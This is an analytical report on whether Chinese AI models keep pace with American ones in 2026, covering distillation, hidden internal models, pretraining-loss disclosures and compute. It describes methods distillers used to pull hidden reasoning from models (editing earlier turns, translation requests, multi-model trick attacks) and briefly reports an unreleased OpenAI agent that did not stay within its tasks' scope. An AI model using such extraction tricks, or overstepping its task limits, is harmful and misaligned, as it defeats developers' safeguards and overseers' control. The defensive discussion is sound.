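Kimi K3 came close to the American leaders in July 2026 although Moonshot has far less compute, and people disagree about how it managed this. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that an American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The disagreement matters for the first premise of the optimistic argument, because followers who depend on distillation stay close only while they can get the leader's outputs.

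### How distillation works

Distillation uses a stronger model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make small, cheap ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, which often breaks the terms on which the teacher's developer sells access.

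The student's developer first sends the teacher many prompts. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the developer can choose prompts to target particular skills. The developer then filters out bad answers, for instance by running any code they contain. In a 2024 project that AsiaOne describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and ended up with 10,750 training examples in two languages.

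The next step is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to write what the teacher wrote. After that, developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. The teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the attempts.

Distillation originally meant something narrower. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each position it gives every possible token a probability. In the original method, the student learns from all of these probabilities. Someone who buys access to a closed model mostly sees only the tokens it finally chose. The two kinds of training minimise different quantities:

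$$L_{\text{text}}=-\sum_t \log q_t(y_t),\qquad L_{\text{full}}=-\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log q_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ and $q_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$ at position $t$, and $y_t$ is the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher gave one word a probability of 60% and another 30%, the full method trains the student on both probabilities, while the text contains only one of the words. Each token of text therefore carries less information than the full set of probabilities, so a distiller who has only the text needs more tokens.

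A follower who copies a rival's published training method still has to do the training and find out what works, whereas a distiller gets some of the results of training that the rival has already paid for.

It is often hard to tell how much a finished model learned from a teacher model. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open Olmo models, describes processes with many stages. A developer might use a GPT model to create examples for a small model that only converts PDFs into clean text, then use that small model to prepare data for other models, which would learn from GPT only very indirectly.

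### From copied style to copied reasoning

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and human raters thought they were about as good as ChatGPT. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, they hardly closed the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that were common in the imitation data.

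DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025, when it used its reasoning model R1 to teach several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The training set had about 800,000 examples, which included R1's written-out reasoning. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, they totaled about 4 billion tokens, around 27 times the largest set in the 2023 experiments. Anson Ho compares the teacher and its students in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics problems, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

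| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

No student matched the teacher on any of the three tests, and the smaller students fell further behind. Judging distillation by MATH alone would greatly overrate it, because how much a student lost depended heavily on the test. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but scored 33.8% on GPQA, less than nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

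Ho estimates that without a teacher, a developer would need several times as much compute for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, to reach the students' GPQA scores. Reaching their MATH scores would take hundreds of times as much or more. Distillation seems to reduce the compute needed by less than this over a broad range of skills. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them, and voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do noticeably worse on questions that require extensive factual knowledge.

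Ho concludes that distillation can probably make a developer's compute go several times as far, but calls the evidence patchy. Nobody has established how savings in tokens, parameters and compute translate into one another.

### How much the hidden reasoning is worth

American developers now show customers only a summary of a reasoning model's working. Two companies, including Anthropic, have tested how much this weakens models trained on the output. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's defences, gives the company's results on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test. Student models trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The models trained on complete reasoning thus failed about 30% fewer tasks.

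The 8.6-point difference is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's tests on the same benchmark, although the set-ups differed. But the experiment measures only how much more a student model gains from full reasoning than from summaries, so a student that scores 71.8% after training on summaries may still have learned a good deal from them.

OpenAI ran a similar comparison for cybersecurity. Another Chinese report, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), describes two groups of student models built on the same base model. The group trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher on security benchmarks than the group trained on summaries and final answers. O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that the advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

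OpenAI also had six AI models take turns trying to trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures cover only the attacks OpenAI tried, and paid distillers have more time and a stronger motive to invent new ones.

Another possible defence is to reveal a model's reasoning but rewrite it so that student models learn less from it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues investigate ways to do this in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), as well as ways to rewrite reasoning so that it leaves a detectable watermark in student models. Google already uses defences that can degrade a student model's performance, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

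### The accusations of 2026

The most detailed public accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with the model. The token counts below are rough because they assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, which is Lambert's guess, repeated by Ho.

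| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding by agents, tool use |

By this estimate, MiniMax collected over 30 times as many tokens as the R1 students trained on, and DeepSeek collected less than half as many as the students trained on. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three companies, accounts for under 1% of the exchanges.

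Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Resellers supplied much of the access. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid the copying among ordinary customers' requests.

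Other American companies made similar complaints that month. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time. It attributed such attempts to companies and researchers worldwide, so the practice is not limited to China.

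The accusations grew more serious in September. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, almost seven times its February figure. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported an operation that began in early July and extracted protected reasoning by manipulating the models, without breaking any encryption. OpenAI connected users in the operation to Moonshot. Anthropic also accused Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, of distilling the cybersecurity skills of American models.

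Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for export controls on chips. Outsiders can't inspect the account data, and a count of exchanges doesn't show what the accused companies did with the answers. The Reuters investigation provides better evidence that the practice is common, because it relies on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one paper, Alibaba researchers describe using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. But these published projects are modest and don't show how much distillation from American models contributed to a flagship model like K3.

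When US Commerce Department staff raised the general charge of distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called the technique standard and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about distillation in November.

### Countermeasures and their first effects

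Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says that new methods had reduced distillers' data harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had done to extract hidden reasoning. It also added filters that catch requests such as those to translate the reasoning into another language, and began charging for requests that the filters block. OpenAI bans whole networks of accounts, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week.

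These defences cost the companies money and inconvenience their customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. O'Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning because it often shows the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

The US government moved more slowly. In September, it publicly accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put the makers of Chinese open models on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American technology, or issued a comprehensive new policy on distillation. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and OpenAI has asked Congress for legislation. The strongest federal measure came on 19 November. It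 requires data centres outside the United States to have a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips.

Both kinds of measure seem to be having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could delay the launch until 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's work, so it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models.

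Moonshot's move shows the main weakness of these defences. A distiller needs only one good teacher, so it can use whichever model near the frontier is least protected. Google's best model was only a little behind Anthropic's in mid-November, so it was a good substitute. If the teacher is an open-weight model, its developer has no accounts to ban, and the distiller can read the full output probabilities.

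### Ho's three routes to catching up

Ho considers distillation as one of three ways a company with a tenth of the leader's compute might compete. It could invent better methods than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or use the leader's models, as in distillation. Each helps only if it benefits the company with less compute more than it benefits the leader. If both become three times as efficient, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage.

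Ho doubts that poorer companies can out-invent richer ones. Scarcity encourages efficiency, and DeepSeek has produced notable methods for saving compute. But most of a developer's compute goes to experiments, so companies with more compute can test more ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Transformers (the design behind modern language models) and reasoning models came from companies with plenty of compute.

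Copying methods produces what economists call spillovers, gains a company gets from its rivals' research. Sometimes it's enough to know that something can be done. After Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes, a small academic team used a few published hints to build a similar system within seven months. Their system scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Reasoning models spread similarly after o1.

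One economic study that Ho cites found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. If that relationship held far beyond the data, a tenfold rise in those companies' spending would multiply the firm's value by 1.6 to 2. Ho notes that market value isn't compute, but an effect of that size would not make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

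Spillovers also help the leaders, because American companies can use the methods and weights that Chinese companies publish. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American company Cognition further trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 with reinforcement learning. The model's score on Cognition's own coding benchmark rose from 30.1% to 42.3%, just short of GPT-5.5's 43.0%.

Distillation is the only one of the three routes that clearly favours the poorer company, because the strongest model has no stronger teacher to learn from. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation still would not close a tenfold compute gap. For example, if it made a follower's compute go four times as far, the effective gap would shrink from 10 to 1 to 2.5 to 1.

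### Does distillation limit how long a lead can last?

If followers can distil any model that is on sale, no developer that sells its best model can stay far ahead for long, whatever its talent or budget. The economics partly support this. A developer has to sell outputs to pay for its next model, and a copier needs only a tiny amount of text compared with what the developer sells. A trillion tokens, a fraction of the suspicious traffic that Anthropic turned away, would be enough for 250 training sets of the size DeepSeek used.

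But the limit depends on the leader's choices. It can hide the reasoning, ban the accounts, or keep its strongest model for itself and a few customers. Each option gives up some revenue, and evidence from the autumn of 2026 suggests that leading companies will accept that loss when they're worried enough.

The other weakness is that imitation transfers only part of the teacher's ability, as it did with the R1 students. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, attributes much of the open models' persistence to constant distillation, but thinks distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, because a model now learns more from its own experience. A student can surpass its teacher if the developer filters out the teacher's mistakes and then adds reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, which followers lack.

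### The shortest possible lag

Even a perfect distiller needs time to catch up. Its minimum lag behind a new model is

$$L_{\min}=t_{\text{access}}+t_{\text{data}}+t_{\text{train}}$$

where the three terms are the time until it can use the model, the time it needs to collect answers, and the time it takes to train on them.

Distillers can gain access to a new model less than a day after its release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Distillers wait much longer if the leading developer holds a model back. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before the public could buy Claude Fable 5.

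Collecting the data can also be quick. A network of 20,000 accounts could gather 800,000 answers by asking 40 questions from each. If that took a week, cutting the number of answers collected each week by 90 to 99% would extend the job to between 10 and 100 weeks, unless the distiller opened more accounts, found a new method or settled for summaries.

Training time depends on whether the follower already has a good base model. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for training at six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through 4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter student takes

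$$6\times(32\times10^{9})\times(4\times10^{9})\approx 7.7\times10^{20}\ \text{operations}$$

At a realistic 400 trillion operations per second for each chip, 64 chips would finish in a little over eight hours. The total is about 1/5,000 of the compute Epoch AI estimates for R1. It excludes the compute Alibaba had already used to train the Qwen base model. A follower that needs a new and larger base model has to train that first, which Ho assumes, for illustration, takes three months.

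The minimum lag is therefore a few weeks for a follower with a strong base model and easy access, and four months or more for one that has to start again. Reinforcement learning adds to both. The best open models of 2026 were typically two to five months behind at release, which fits this range. But their lag would also fit if they had caught up mainly through their own research, so it is not evidence that distillation determines how quickly they catch up.

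### How much of Kimi K3 came from distillation

In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argued in July that distillation contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree", if at all. He credits Moonshot's execution. The company reported that changes to the model's design, along with better data and training methods, made training K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as training Kimi K2. He also thinks catching up is cheaper than inventing the next approach, with or without distillation.

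The dates support him. K3 nearly matched Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index only five weeks after Fable 5 came out. Nobody could collect Fable 5's answers, train a new model of K3's size and test it in that time, so Fable 5 could have influenced only the last stage of K3's training. The older American models that Moonshot could have used for longer mostly scored lower than K3 on that index. OpenAI's evidence of a campaign starts in July, which is also too late to explain much of K3's performance.

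The pattern of K3's strengths points weakly the other way. In February, Anthropic had listed coding, data analysis and tool use among Moonshot's targets, and K3 was strong at front-end code and office work but weak at research mathematics. One would expect this pattern from a model trained on Claude's answers in those areas, but also from a company that concentrated on the work customers pay for. Lambert is probably right that distillation was not the main cause, though "relatively small" is hard to reconcile with reports that Moonshot's work slowed once the safeguards improved.

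The safeguards could test whether American outputs were the main reason Chinese models stayed close. If they were, the lag should grow once Chinese labs collect at least 90% less of that output. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still only about two months behind at its release in November, but Moonshot may have gathered the data for it before the safeguards took effect. The next major models from Moonshot and Z.ai would be more informative, but the new chip rule could delay both. If they arrive late or weak in 2027, it will be difficult to tell how much of the damage came from losing access to American outputs and how much from losing compute.

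## What companies have disclosed about unreleased models

When Moonshot and Z.ai release their next models, analysts will compare them with the best models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Both American companies have better internal models, which their staff can use but the public cannot, and each published measurements of such models in late 2026.

Comparing released models measures the gap between what customers can get from the leader and from the follower. The optimistic argument depends on the gap between the models the developers have internally, which they can use for research or hacking without ever selling them. The two gaps are the same if both developers wait equally long before releasing a model, but if the leader waits longer, the follower looks closer than it is.

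### From internal use to release

Companies rarely say when a model was first ready, so the list of cases with usable dates is short.

| Model | Earliest known date | Wider access | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished, August 2022 | General release, 14 March 2023 | 218 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Selected organisations, 7 April 2026 | 42 |
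| Claude Fable 5, of the same class | Internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | General release, 9 June 2026 | 105 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal work under way, 7 August 2026 | Restricted release, early September 2026 | At least 27 |
| OpenAI's next Astra model | September 2026 | OpenAI decided against release | – |
| Anthropic internal model | August 2026 | None by 4 December 2026 | At least 95 |
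| Anthropic internal model | September 2026 | None by 4 December 2026 | At least 65 |

The GPT-4 figure comes from Cloutier and colleagues, who count from the end of training. They assume Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February, which would add nine days to the 105 days.

Companies have disclosed more about Mythos Preview than about any other unreleased model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training suggested very strong general capabilities, so the company, for the first time, spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The model later proved able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic gave it only to partners that maintain important software, and limited them to using it for cybersecurity. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction.

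The 105 days run from 24 February, when staff received "the first early version" of Mythos Preview, to the day the public could buy a comparable model, Fable 5. Some of that time went into further development, since the version that Anthropic described in April was a later one. Fable 5 was also a different model from Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, as two configurations of a new model.

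Anthropic's hidden lead in those 15 weeks was large by the standards of the public rankings. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's own index scores, concludes that the company made about half a year's normal progress in two months. But Scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI, only slightly above the 159.4 of GPT-5.5 Pro, which Anthropic's nearest rival, OpenAI, released in April. If that estimate is right, Anthropic's hidden lead over OpenAI's products lasted about two months. Its lead over the Chinese companies lasted much longer, since Kimi K3 was still well short of 161 in July.

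OpenAI's best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). It paused some internal work to add stricter safeguards and delayed the wider release (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026). The release came about four weeks later. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) describes a version restricted to defensive uses, with the advanced functions opening in stages to participants in a programme for defenders.

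OpenAI has not said when its staff began using Astra, so 27 days is a minimum. In July, scaling01 presumed that GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had already finished training. If so, Astra's delay was at least seven weeks.

In late September, OpenAI said it would not release its next Astra model because the agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks (Kobie 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). An unreleased model has no release date, so any average of delays excludes it and is therefore too short.

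### What pretraining loss measures

The disclosures of late 2026 show how much better some of the unreleased models are. OpenAI's chief scientist published the first, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), on 22 November. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Both posts chart pretraining loss over several years and include unreleased models.

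During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Give the model the start of a sentence, look up the probability it assigned to the token that really came next, and take the negative natural logarithm. Then do this for every token and average the results:

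$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln q_t(y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token that came next at position $t$, $q_t(y_t)$ is the probability the model assigned to it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39. At 50% the loss would be 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero. OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity.

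The test text has to be new to the model, because a low loss on text it has already seen might only reflect memorization. OpenAI tests on code from its private codebase. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling that codebase "a very good held out" because it has never been public.

### How far ahead the hidden models are

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best released model, reached 0.761. An unreleased model from November reached 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The four losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40%, 47% and 48% for the right token.

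*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, a drop of 0.029 takes a little over two months. At the 2022 to 2025 rate, it would have taken 16 months. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Another drop of 0.029 would bring OpenAI to 0.703, just above that range.

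Anthropic disclosed three internal models and gave their losses and their scores on its own variant of the ECI, which makes its post the more useful of the two for measuring a gap. Those scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

| Anthropic model | Date in 2026 | Status | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Released | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August | Unreleased | 0.238 | 175.8 |
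| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Released | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | Unreleased | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Released | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | Unreleased | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model is the strongest that Anthropic's staff use. It is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the best model the company sells. Anthropic's best released model gained 9.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, so the 6.9-point gap is about three and a half months of progress at that rate. The same calculation using loss instead of points gives about four and a half months.

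The table also gives a rough estimate of how long Anthropic has a given level of ability internally before releasing it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November but already had a model with a higher index score in September, six to ten weeks earlier. This assumes the dates on the chart are when the internal models were ready for use.

### What the curves leave out

Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect what that stage adds. Partly for this reason, Kaplan objects to using loss as a common limit, though he calls it an excellent research tool. OpenAI's models show how much loss can miss. The index scores here are Anthropic's.

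| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed while the index rose 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but was much less capable. The mismatch between loss and index score is smaller for Anthropic's August model. Its loss almost equalled Fable 5.2's, which alone would suggest that Anthropic had held back Fable 5.2's abilities for about three months. But the August model's index score was 3.6 points lower, and Anthropic passed Fable 5.2's score only in September. OpenAI's unreleased model has no index score, so its real distance from GPT-6.2 Astra could be well over or well under two months, depending on how much reinforcement learning it has had.

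The two charts also don't show which company is ahead, because Anthropic's loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's of 0.732 come from different measurements. Scores also vary with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

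Anthropic's index scores favour Claude because the company tested Claude in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, nearly ten points below Anthropic's November model, but the November model, unlike Astra, is not for sale.

Both companies chose what to disclose, and both were arguing for a policy. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits on how low a model's loss can go, and not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan wants a broader set of measures, arguing that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how training winds down, because customers don't pay for low loss. Either company could have left out a disappointing model, or one too valuable to mention, without outsiders knowing.

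Still, the disclosures are probably not empty boasting. Pachocki concedes that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and the two companies have promised to give independent testers access much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators could test the unreleased models directly.

### Correcting a lag for hidden models

Suppose that on 1 December a follower releases a model that matches one the leader released on 1 September. The public lag is three months. If the leader's staff had been using their model since 1 May, the leader was at that level seven months before the follower's release. If the follower had its own model ready on 1 November, the true lag is six months. In general,

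$$\text{true lag}=\text{public lag}+h_L-h_F$$

where $h_L$ is how long the leader held back the model that the follower has matched, and $h_F$ is how long the follower held back its own. With a public lag of three months and a leader that waits four, the true lag is at most seven. It could be less even if the follower released its model at once, because what the leader's staff had on 1 May may have been an early version that improved before release.

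This formula uses the delay for the model that the follower has matched, so Anthropic's November model does not add to Kimi K3.1 Pro's backward-looking lag. It does lengthen the forward-looking lag, because Moonshot now has more catching up to do.

Epoch AI's data put the average public lag between open and closed models at about six months in early 2026. Adding the six to ten weeks from Anthropic's index scores raises it to roughly seven and a half to eight months. Adding the 15 weeks from the Mythos case instead raises it to roughly nine and a half. The larger correction probably fits cybersecurity best, because both American companies held back the most there.

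These totals still leave out the follower's own delay, about which much less is known. The two charts cover no Chinese developer. Scaling01 adds a month to account for shorter Chinese safety testing, but that figure is a rough guess. A Chinese company may also have less reason to wait if it needs a strong launch to win customers from better-known rivals, though a single internal date from Moonshot would be stronger evidence than this argument about incentives.

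Most of the visible delays on the Chinese side are in releasing weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August but delayed the release of its weights. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was in Artificial Analysis' ranking in October, and its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka's count of open models uses the date the weights come out. That date is right for anyone who wants to download the model, but too late for measuring the gap between the United States and China, because the Chinese developer had the model earlier. Subtracting the delay corrects a lag measured from the release of the weights but would distort one measured from the launch.

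### Withholding as a choice

Holding a model back also makes it harder to copy, because distillers cannot collect answers from a model that is not on sale. If the leader waits four months to release a model, the earliest that distillers can start is also delayed by four months. The delay hides part of the current gap and may widen the next one. The size of this effect depends on what the other leaders are selling. Once GPT-5.5 Pro was on sale, distillers without access to Mythos Preview could use a model of roughly similar general ability, though perhaps not similar hacking ability.

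Commercial pressure discourages long delays before release. A developer has already paid to train a model in internal use but earns nothing from customers until it releases the model, and rivals keep releasing theirs in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average, so a company that waits 15 weeks can expect to miss about two rounds of releases. According to the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, OpenAI is releasing the model anyway because it took "years of research and big bets".

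Companies have sold models while holding back their most dangerous abilities. OpenAI did this with Astra, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, describes the company as especially cautious after an earlier security incident. A general index can then be accurate about what the public gets in mathematics or office work but badly wrong about cybersecurity.

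A developer is also under less pressure to sell a model if using it internally is worth more than selling it, which could happen if the model greatly speeds up the developer's own research. The developer would then lose little by delaying release for a long time, and the delay would help the leader most.

On 30 November, according to 机器之心, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its model weights. Labs that trail Anthropic can keep working during those weeks, so the delay should shrink their true lag by up to six weeks, even if public rankings show no change for months. Amodei has also suggested waiting some days before letting a newly trained internal model work on AI research.

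## What data on compute, money and use show about real-world power

A lag, even one corrected for hidden models, compares one copy of the leader's model with one copy of the follower's. An actor's power also depends on how many copies it can run, how fast they run and which tools they can use, as well as on its money, customers and access to institutions. The second premise of the optimistic argument, that similar test scores mean similar power, therefore needs a different kind of evidence.

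### Ten times as many copies

Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models, but A has enough chips to run 100,000 copies and B has enough for 10,000. How much A gains from the extra copies depends on the work they do.

If the work can be split into independent pieces, A gets the full tenfold advantage. Suppose each copy can check one program a day for security flaws, and there are 100,000 programs to check. A finishes in one day and B in ten, so for nine days A knows about flaws that B hasn't found yet.

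Many projects also include steps that must be done in order. Suppose a project needs ten days of such steps, plus 100,000 copy-days of work that the copies can share. A, with 100,000 copies, takes 10 + 1 = 11 days, and B, with 10,000, takes 10 + 10 = 20, so ten times as many copies makes A less than twice as fast. Adding copies could never get A below ten days, though A could use some of its spare chips to make each copy run faster.

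Extra copies also allow more attempts at a hard problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, and 100 give 63%. Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise a success, such as a break-in that works or a proof that a computer can check. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller than these figures.

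### Who has the chips

In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but argued that the United States would keep an advantage because it owned far more chips, and better ones. The first prediction was premature, judging by Epoch's scores, but the second has held up well. The consultancy BCG cites an Exponential View analysis that gives the United States eight times as much AI computing power as China. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from November 2026, the writer Dan Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven to one. On either figure, the United States has nearly nine-tenths of the two countries' combined AI computing power.

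China's problem is mostly a shortage of advanced chips. BCG reports a much smaller gap in total data centre capacity, with more than 50 gigawatts in the United States and 31 in China at the end of 2025.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the compute at one of China's largest AI sites. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on Huawei's buildings at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and worked out how much heat they could remove. From this they estimated that the servers could draw 286 megawatts across four buildings, one of which was not yet running. They inferred from Huawei's chip sales that the other three hold about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these match about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

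SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much compute as China's Horinger site. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed in depth are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Huawei had sold a total of 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each has 0.76 times the compute of an H100, so together they equal about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60% of Colossus 2's compute.

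SpaceX owns the largest site, but its AI business, SpaceXAI, was not among the three companies nearest the frontier in early December. Compute does not guarantee a leading model, which is one reason to measure compute and model capability separately.

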